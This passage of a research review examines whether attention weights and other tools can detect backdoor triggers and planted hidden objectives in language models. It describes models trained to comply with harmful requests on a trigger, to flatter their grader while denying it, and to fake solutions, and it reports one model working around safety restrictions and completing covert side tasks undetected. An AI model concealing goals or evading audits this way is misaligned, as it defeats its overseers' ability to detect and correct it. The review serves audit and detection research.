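Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some harmless tasks of this kind require a sink. In the paper's task, one token in each text carries a trigger mark. At that token, the model must output the average of the token vectors so far, excluding the start marker, and at every other token it must output zero.

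To output zero before the trigger and the average of the ordinary tokens at the trigger, a model with one attention layer must attend to the start marker until the trigger appears. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens before then, their value vectors would have to be nearly zero to keep them out of the output, and the model couldn't report their average at the trigger. As the model's worst error approaches zero, its weight on the marker at positions other than the trigger approaches 1. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must behave this way at some position. A model whose attention weights don't have to sum to 1 can do the task without attending to the marker.

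Such heads make the drifting results in BERT classifiers, where a head that normally focuses on a separator shifts to the trigger, harder to interpret, because a harmless head can also leave its sink on some inputs. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues of a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to the first token on Wikipedia-like text but spreads its attention in varied patterns on code. An auditor who compared a code prompt with an ordinary one would see a large change in that head's attention.

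In their BERT experiments, Lyu and colleagues rarely saw attention drift in clean classifiers, but this may be because they inserted neutral words, which harmless attention heads are unlikely to respond to. They might have seen more false alarms if they had inserted apostrophes, code or other features that clean models have learned to detect.

### Multiplying the weight by the value

One way to filter out sinks, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In BERT, the two factors tend to cancel for the tokens that act as sinks. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator marker, −0.34 for the marker that starts the text, and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for other tokens. (At −1, the largest weights would always go with the shortest vectors.) The product was also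 more accurate than the weight alone at matching German words with their English translations inside a translation model, which suggests that it at least partly reflects how the model uses each word.

However, when a common word and a rare one get the same attention weight, the product is usually larger for the rare one. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between that rank and the length of the word's vector in BERT. Average attention weight had almost no correlation with the rank (0.06). Triggers are often rare phrases, but surnames and chemical names are often rare too, so an auditor using this measure should compare the suspect phrase with harmless phrases that are equally rare.

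Multiplying attention weights by value vector length can also make a harmless head look more suspicious. In the apostrophe head, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so multiplying removes the sink and makes the apostrophe stand out even more. The result accurately shows that the head responds to apostrophes, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether anyone would object to that behavior.

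### Models built to avoid sinks

Some newer models let a head attend to nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $b$ is the bias for the head, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights no longer have to sum to 1. With two tokens whose scores are both 0 and a bias of 4, each token gets a weight of about 0.02 instead of 0.5, and the remaining 0.96 goes to no token.

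A second method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. In the final layer, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens, so a model without sinks can still have sharp peaks in attention. Qiu and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use the gate.

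Raschka points out in *gated attention* that the gate acts after the head has computed its attention weights and does not alter them. The sink disappears because a model trained with the gate has another way to silence a head. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports this explanation. Gates that depended on the model's current internal state removed sinks, but gates that were fixed or depended only on the token or its position did not. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), developers can't simply add such a gate to a finished model, because the model has to learn with it from the start.

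Gating is another reason a large attention weight can have a small effect. If a head gives a strange phrase a weight of 0.9 but the gate multiplies the head's output by 0.01, the phrase contributes almost nothing through that head. In models with gated attention, an auditor has to consider the gate as well as the weight and the value.

Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 93 layers, according to its model card. Of these, 24 use gated softmax attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over all earlier tokens. A standard attention heat map would therefore cover only about a quarter of the model's layers.

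The effect of a gate may also depend on a model's size and training. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about one million parameters each and found that the gate did not have its published effect. Changing the training objective without changing the architecture removed almost all of the sink. Results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones, but they are a reason not to take a baseline from a different kind of model, since a stripe on the first token is normal in Llama 3.1 and would be surprising in Qwen3-Next.

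### Phrases that are meant to change the output

Developers also build triggers into their models on purpose. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to adjust how much they reason based on a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". Changing "low" to "high" raised the larger model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 56.3% to 95.8% when it worked without tools. This behaviour fits the two-branch formula for a conditional policy, and OpenAI documents it openly.

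Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce strange attention patterns. A company might train a model to write a one-line summary whenever a message begins with "Ticket:". The model would have to detect that word and change its output, much as a backdoored model does with its trigger, and its attention might change in the same way.

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a model already contains a "near-infinite number of backdoor-like things". Their example is "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. They think this works more or less like a backdoor, but that nobody needs to defend against it. A search for arbitrary backdoors would therefore produce many false positives.

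Their experiments show that the problem extends beyond sensible instructions. They trained models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, then tried a list of known triggers and 12,000 random tokens from the vocabulary. In most models, the planted trigger was among the most effective, but many unplanted tokens also made the models comply. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle.

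An auditor who found one of these accidental triggers would have found a real weakness, but not the phrase that the attacker chose. Hughes and colleagues tried to distinguish accidental triggers from planted ones by measuring how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusing requests. This measure, combined with a measure of refusal itself, identified the planted trigger 42% of the time, whereas the gradient-based searches never found it.

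The backdoored models also differed from clean ones in ways unrelated to the trigger. They were more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ranged from about 7.5 points below to about 10 points above that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to see something "weird" about these models but hard to recover the trigger. An attention detector developed on such models could learn to detect the side effects of crude training, which a more careful attacker would avoid.

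### Whether the auditor must know the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues go further and claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Their reasons are that models contain too many harmless triggers and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

The second reason is too strong, because a backdoor that may leave no trace in the model's ordinary answers can still leave one elsewhere. Microsoft's scanner often recovers triggers from text that the model has memorised. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Snigdha Khilar describes a method that examines only the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights. It uses no information about the unwanted behaviour and doesn't run the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, its top candidate from the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger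 phrase.

These were small models of about 360 million parameters that answered questions about capital cities. The method also needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Khilar tested two trigger designs against an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to evade it, and the method failed on both. Still, the 14 successes refute the claim that a defender can never find a trigger without knowing its purpose.

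The first reason is better. When a scanner finds a phrase that changes a model's answers, someone has to decide whether the change is acceptable, which requires a view about what the model should do. For example, an auditor would accept "Respond Spanish:" but reject "Quartz ledger:", which makes Khilar's model agree with wrong answers. Even Microsoft's scanner needs a separate final test for each kind of behaviour. An auditor can start without knowing the attacker's aim, but will need at least a list of unacceptable behaviours to interpret the results.

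### Decoy phrases as controls

Khilar's experiments include a control that the attention studies lack. During training, each model saw several decoys, which are phrases that resemble the trigger but always come before honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". Each decoy appeared about as often as the trigger, so the model had to learn that "Quartz ledger:" changes the answer and "Quartz tally:" doesn't.

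Khilar counted the method as successful only if its top candidate was a token from the trigger. Without decoys, a method could pass by detecting that some phrase had appeared unusually often at the start of training prompts. The decoys also exposed a mistake the method made when Khilar kept training from changing the early layers it reads first. It failed on both models with the trigger "Pelican dossier:", returning "hawk" and "folder", and "Pelican folder:" was one of the decoys.

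The method also needed a baseline from clean models. It first measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token. These raw scores had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean models, so they mostly reflected the base model that both shared. Khilar therefore converted each token's score into a number of standard deviations above its average in clean models:

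$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{clean average}}{\text{clean standard deviation}}$$

If a token scores 5 in the suspect model, and clean models average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, $z$ is 4. In one comparison, using $z$ found the trigger in all three models, while using the raw score found it in none.

Even clean models can be a poor baseline if their training differs from the suspect model's. The same statistic can also flag a model as backdoored without identifying the trigger. At first it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a typical size, it flagged none. Attention could also vary with the learning rate, and researchers wouldn't notice if they trained all the clean models in a study the same way.

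A study of attention could use decoys similarly. In the double-triangle pattern, for example, the prompt's tokens attend very little to the trigger. The researcher would place the trigger, each decoy and a new phrase, all of equal length, at the start of the same prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average attention weight is 0.007 on the trigger, 0.008 on the decoys and 0.040 on the new phrase. The model would attend little to any phrase it had often seen at the start of a prompt, so low attention would not be evidence of a backdoor. If the decoys averaged 0.040 instead, exposure to the phrase couldn't explain the low attention to the trigger.

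Petrowitsch and colleagues controlled for exposure with a second model. Decoys do so within one model, which rules out accidental differences between two training runs, but they also change the backdoor. A model that must distinguish "Quartz ledger:" from "Quartz tally:" may attend more closely to the phrase than one that can respond to any phrase containing "Quartz". A careful study would use both controls.

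An auditor can't add decoys to a model that somebody else has already trained, so the decoy control belongs in the experiments that test a detector. An auditor may be able to approximate it by measuring attention to standard headers that probably appeared often in the model's training data, such as common system prompts.

Even a signal that passes the decoy test may not come from the part of the model that produces the behaviour. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a trigger token first.

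### What a positive result is worth

To estimate how strongly a positive result indicates a backdoor, suppose that 1 model in 100 has one. Among 10,000 models, 100 would be backdoored and 9,900 clean.

In the BERT experiments on IMDB reviews, 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones had a drifting semantic head, a likelihood ratio of 7.9. If 100 of 10,000 models were backdoored, a test for such heads would flag 79 backdoored models and 990 clean ones at those rates. A flagged model would then have about a 7% chance (79 in 1,069) of being backdoored.

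Drifting separator heads appeared in 86% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, a test for these heads would flag 86 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so a flagged model would have about a 46% chance of being backdoored. That chance is sensitive to the rate in clean models and would fall to 30% if the true rate were 2%.

When a model fails both tests, we can multiply the two ratios only if the tests are independent among backdoored models and also among clean ones. Multiplying would give a ratio of 679 and a probability of 87%. But both tests respond to the same inserted word in the same model, so a clean model that fails one may well be more likely to fail the other.

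An auditor who has to guess the trigger will also miss it sometimes, which lowers the numerator of both ratios.

Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models on its first task, or 88%, and none of 13 clean ones. An observed false positive rate of zero can't go into the ratio, but the result does set an upper limit on the true rate. If the scanner wrongly flags a share $p$ of clean models, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 13 is $(1-p)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

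$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At a false positive rate of 21%, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and about 2,080 of the 9,900 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of being backdoored. The true rate may be much lower than 21%, which would make that chance higher, but we can't tell from the experiment. Khilar's detector raised no false alarms on six clean models, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at 39%.

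The table shows how the answer changes with the share of models that are backdoored.

| Positive result | Likelihood ratio | 1 in 10 backdoored | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting semantic head | 7.9 | 47% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Drifting separator head | 86 | 91% | 46% | 8% |
| Scanner flag, at the 21% limit | 4.2 | 32% | 4% | 0.4% |

Nobody knows which column applies to real models, but testing more clean models would at least narrow down the likelihood ratio. If 1 model in 100 is backdoored and the scanner detects 88% of them, its false positive rate must be below about 0.9% before a flagged model is more likely than not to be backdoored. Researchers would need to test about 340 clean models with no false alarms to establish that at 95% confidence. The test set should include models with documented triggers and harmless fine-tuning, which are the most likely sources of error.

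A flag can still be useful at these odds if the auditor follows it up. The scanner supplies the phrase that changed the model's answers, and anyone can test that phrase on the model. This might make most of the clean models easy to rule out.

### Why the ratios don't apply to hidden objectives

All of these ratios compare models that researchers backdoored to models they didn't. The backdoored models have a secret rule but no wider goal, so the experiments don't show how often a model with a concealed goal would have a drifting head.

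Even a correct detection of a backdoor is weak evidence of a hidden objective. Suppose a model has a 46% chance of being backdoored and one backdoor in twenty (an invented figure) serves a wider hidden objective. The chance that the model has a backdoor of this kind is then about 2%.

The tests could also miss hidden objectives entirely. If a model that flatters its grader in every conversation is just as likely as an honest one to have a drifting head, the likelihood ratio for a hidden objective is 1, however well the test detects backdoors.

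## Audits of models with a planted hidden objective

If a model pursues a goal in most of its replies, there may be no trigger phrase for a scanner to find. In an auditing game, researchers plant such a goal in a model and test whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it.

### The auditing game of Marks and colleagues

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in conversation, holding back five to see whether it would exploit those too. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues later followed the same three stages, with some simplifications,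 to build the grader-pleasing model described earlier.

The last stage fits the objective. One of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit a model's training may have distorted its behaviour, so a model that aims for high scores has a reason to hide that aim.

Four teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had neither, could only prompt the model, and failed, so it is unclear from the game whether the weights or the data mattered more.

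Marks and colleagues credit the audits' successes to sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and analysis of the training data. They don't credit attention weights, though someone may have examined them and found nothing worth reporting.

Two of the behavioural attacks avoid asking the assistant directly. In one, the model writes the user's next message, and in the other it continues a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. Sheshadri and colleagues report that these attacks revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, respectively. In their own copy of the model, both attacks almost never worked after the final stage of training, so results from one planted objective may not carry over even to a close replica.

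Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replay the auditing game. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

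### One internal feature behind many quirks

To show that a model has an objective and not just a collection of habits, an auditor looks for one internal cause behind many behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found a candidate in their replica. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model, they examined the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films, quoted country populations or urged people to vote. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases.

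This suggests that the model had connected the quirks to what it had read about reward models. But the researchers already knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text. The researchers also don't report suppressing it to see whether the quirks stopped.

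An attention head might provide similar evidence if it behaved in the same unusual way before every quirk, but the replication did not look for such a head.

### AuditBench

A single planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then discouraged confessions in two ways, training some models on replies with the revealing parts removed and others with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

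AuditBench tests whether undisclosed behaviours can be found, and only some of these behaviours are hidden objectives. The behaviours include flattery, secret loyalty and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. One model clearly has a goal, since it secretly tries to make users emotionally attached to it, but another has something closer to a habit of becoming peppier as a conversation goes on.

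An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results across all 56 models.

| What the agent could use in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
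| Samples of the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these tools are black-box, which means they use only the model's text. White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal values, did best on models trained on documents but not with KTO. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. White-box tools made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations (34.4% against 33.5%). On models trained with KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

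The gain from 40.2% to 46.9% is an average over only 14 models, one for each behaviour, so a single behaviour can account for much of it. For example, the agent detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it. That difference alone would raise the tool's average over 14 models by about 3 percentage points. Two black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

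Even useful evidence didn't always lead the agents to the right answer. In a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder surfaced features about competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The success rates also can't be turned into likelihood ratios, because AuditBench measures how often an agent identifies a behaviour that is known to exist, but not how often it would raise a false alarm. The agent has to make ten guesses about every model, so it would report a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model too.

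### What the white-box tools read

None of AuditBench's white-box tools reads attention weights. They all work on the vectors that pass between layers:

| Tool | Internal signal |
|---|---|
| Steering vectors (two versions) | The difference between layer 40 vectors for two contrasting sets of prompts, which the tool adds back while the model answers |
| Sparse autoencoder | Layer 50 vectors, rewritten as a sum of features |
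| Logit lens | Layer 50 vectors, converted directly into predictions of the next token |
| Activation oracle | Layer 40 vectors, which another language model describes in words |

These vectors contain information that attention has moved between tokens, but they don't show which head moved it or from where. AuditBench's results therefore don't measure how well an attention tool would work.

Such a tool would face at least one of the same problems. The researchers found raw white-box output too long and noisy for an agent to use, and had to filter it several times. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so a 200-token text produces about 103 million attention weights, not counting those that must be zero. Someone would have to decide in advance which weights an auditor should see.

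### A search that tried attention and discarded it

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test of attention on undisclosed behaviour, though the test is brief. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. In one scenario, a model receives ten facts about a situation, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and judges whether a request violates policy. The hidden rule uses one to four of these facts. Some models explain their rule honestly, some give no explanation, and some confidently describe a false rule.

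An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. When the model gave no explanation, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without tools for inspecting the model's internals. The best gradient-based method, which estimates how much each fact affects the decision, raised this to 79.7%. With models that described a false rule, the same method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 78.7%. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

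Zhong and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the gradient scores depended mostly on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule, while the logit lens scores depended more on which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it. Attention could have the same weakness, since a head might attend to the price in every description of a car even if the price doesn't affect the decision.

The researchers also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours looking for better methods. It tried 78 variants and discarded more than 45, including some that used attention weights. This is weak evidence that attention is uninformative, because the search started from an agent that already used gradients, which may have supplied the same useful information.

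Still, attention patterns should have had a good chance of revealing the hidden rule in these models. Fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices of the attention heads, so it had to introduce the rule through those heads. But it could have done so by changing the value vectors, leaving the attention weights looking ordinary.

These rules are also conditional policies over ten visible facts. They don't test a goal that a model pursues across many kinds of conversation.

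### Predicting behaviour under changed inputs

Audits of planted behaviours may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on behaviours nobody had planted. They collected surprising replies from ordinary models, edited the prompts, and measured which edits changed the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program that called a function with the numbers 10 and 2. It misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 replies. The function's familiar parameter names, "max" and "min", had evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

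The researchers then showed another AI a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. The AI could either rely on the transcript alone or also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes internal vectors in words. None of the three tools improved predictions, whichever of three companies' AIs made them.

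The tools usually revealed both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that produces descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games than on naturally arising behaviours because narrow fine-tuning makes a planted behaviour stand out inside the model. For example, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so the auditor has no such concept to find.

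This has mixed implications for attention, which the study did not test. Attention weights refer only to tokens in the text, so they can't directly identify a secret concept that is absent from it. But they do link one token to another, which is the kind of connection the three tools failed to provide. Attention might be more useful for explaining why the parameter names misled Gemma than for finding a planted objective, though an auditor would still have to test whether the link was causal.

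### What developers use in their own audits

Anthropic publishes system cards, which report on the testing of its models before release. The accounts of its alignment audits from 2025 and 2026 describe several kinds of evidence, but don't present attention weights as a basis for their conclusions.

According to Anthropic, the 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4 used an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues describe the use of interpretability tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) to study questions that the models' text can't settle, such as whether a model privately recognises that it is being tested. They note that most of these findings come with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

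Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5 card that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. The third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability* lists sparse autoencoder features among the methods used for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with gradients used to identify the features that matter causally.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers an automated behavioural audit, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of its training data. The review looked for signs that the model was thinking about its grader, which is relevant to an objective like the one in the auditing game. Monitoring found rare cases of the model working around safety restrictions. Anthropic concluded that these actions served the user's task rather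 than an independent goal. Its summary bases this conclusion on the model's behaviour.

The analyses of the model's internals appear in the card's section on how reliable the alignment assessment is, which suggests that they are meant to check the behavioural evidence. That check matters more for this model than for most because Anthropic found it unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without being detected.

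Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's audit methods work in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the absence of false alarms on only two harmless models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 78%, by the calculation used earlier for Microsoft's scanner.

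### Why there is no untriggered input

Researchers who study a backdoor can compare a model's attention with and without the trigger. They can't do this for an objective that is active on every input, because there are no untriggered prompts to use as a baseline. An attention head that behaves oddly because of the objective may do so on every prompt, and so look normal for that model.

Some planted objectives only partly have this problem. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three objectives, one of which is to promote a fictional dessert brand. They appear on certain prompts but not on harmless control prompts. The method uses a panel of other models to predict the model's internal vectors, subtracts that prediction, and looks for features in the remainder that differ between the two sets of prompts. Suppressing those features reduced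 the share of replies showing the objective from 100% to zero. But an auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't know which prompts to put in each set.

In the same experiment, suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. At least in these models, the objective seems to act while the model writes its reply, so an attention heat map of the prompt alone could miss it.

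When there are no triggered and untriggered inputs to compare, the baseline has to be another model. The easiest to obtain is an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the objective developed. For the grader-pleasing model, the natural comparison is between the versions from before and after it was trained not to confess.

In a real model, however, an objective might develop gradually during training that also teaches the model to program and follow instructions, and all of this could change its attention patterns. If the model acquired the objective at the very start of training, there would be no checkpoint without it to compare against.

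Comparing a model with a panel of other models avoids the need for old checkpoints, but attention heads in models with different designs don't correspond to one another. If several developers train in similar ways, their models could also share the same objective, which would then look normal.

The best baseline is a twin, a model that receives the same training without the objective, but the training must not damage one model more than the other. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that models with equally strong planted behaviours can differ greatly in other ways. One group of the *Pando* models retained only 86% of the original model's score for chat quality, and retraining them by another method recovered much of the loss. In a separate set of 19 models, behaviours were easier to find with the logit lens in models with better general knowledge (a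 correlation of 0.76). As with the backdoored models in ToxScreen, an attention detector could be picking up such side effects.

### An experiment that would test attention

No published study appears to have tested whether attention anomalies can reveal a hidden objective. The grader-pleasing model would be a good starting point, because its training recipe is public. The experiment would need four kinds of model:

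| | Learns to exploit the biases | Sees the same replies, with the preferred one chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| **No training against confession** | Open objective | No objective |
| **Training against confession** | Hidden objective | No objective, and denies having one |

The second training stage uses pairs of replies and rewards one reply in each pair. If researchers choose the rewarded reply at random, a twin is trained on the same text without consistent rewards for the biases. They would still have to confirm that the twins don't exploit the biases, since all four kinds were trained on the documents.

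The model in the bottom right learns to give the same denials as the hidden-objective model, but its denials are true. Without it, an attention pattern caused by learning to deny things could pass for a sign of concealment. If $a$ is the average anomaly score for each kind of model, the part specific to concealing an objective is

$$(a_{\text{hidden}} - a_{\text{open}}) - (a_{\text{denies}} - a_{\text{none}})$$

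Suppose models with a hidden objective score 0.30 and models with an open one score 0.18. Suppose also that, among models with no objective, those trained to deny having one score 0.22 and the others score 0.12. Denial training then raises the score by 0.10 even when there is no objective to hide, so only 0.02 of the 0.12 gap between the hidden-objective and open-objective models is specific to hiding one.

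The models would write different replies, and different words produce different attention. Researchers should therefore run every model on the same prewritten transcripts, including replies with and without the quirks, and measure attention from the reply's tokens as well as the prompt's. If a reply says July has "31.0 days", for example, they could check where each model attends just before the unnecessary decimal.

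Researchers should choose the anomaly score and the relevant heads using models with some objectives, then test them on models with different ones. Otherwise the detector might only learn to recognise a specific objective, such as a preference for decimals. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 5%, they would need to test it on 59 models without a hidden objective and get no false alarms. That is feasible with small models, since Zhong and colleagues trained 720. Some of the comparison models should have open objectives, because a detector that also flags those is detecting objectives without distinguishing hidden ones from open ones.

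Researchers could test whether the unusual attention helps produce the behaviour by running a hidden-objective model with its own value vectors but the attention weights that its twin computes on the same transcript. If the planted quirks become less likely and ordinary predictions stay about as good, the difference in attention probably contributes to the behaviour. Swapping in weights that differ from the originals by the same amount but come from another hidden-objective model would show how much of the change is due to disruption.

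Finally, an auditing agent should try the attention tool on models whose objectives it doesn't know. AuditBench already provides a suitable test. Its agent finds 35.5% of behaviours by chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool. Researchers should add models without planted behaviours and let the agent report finding nothing, so that the test also measures false alarms.
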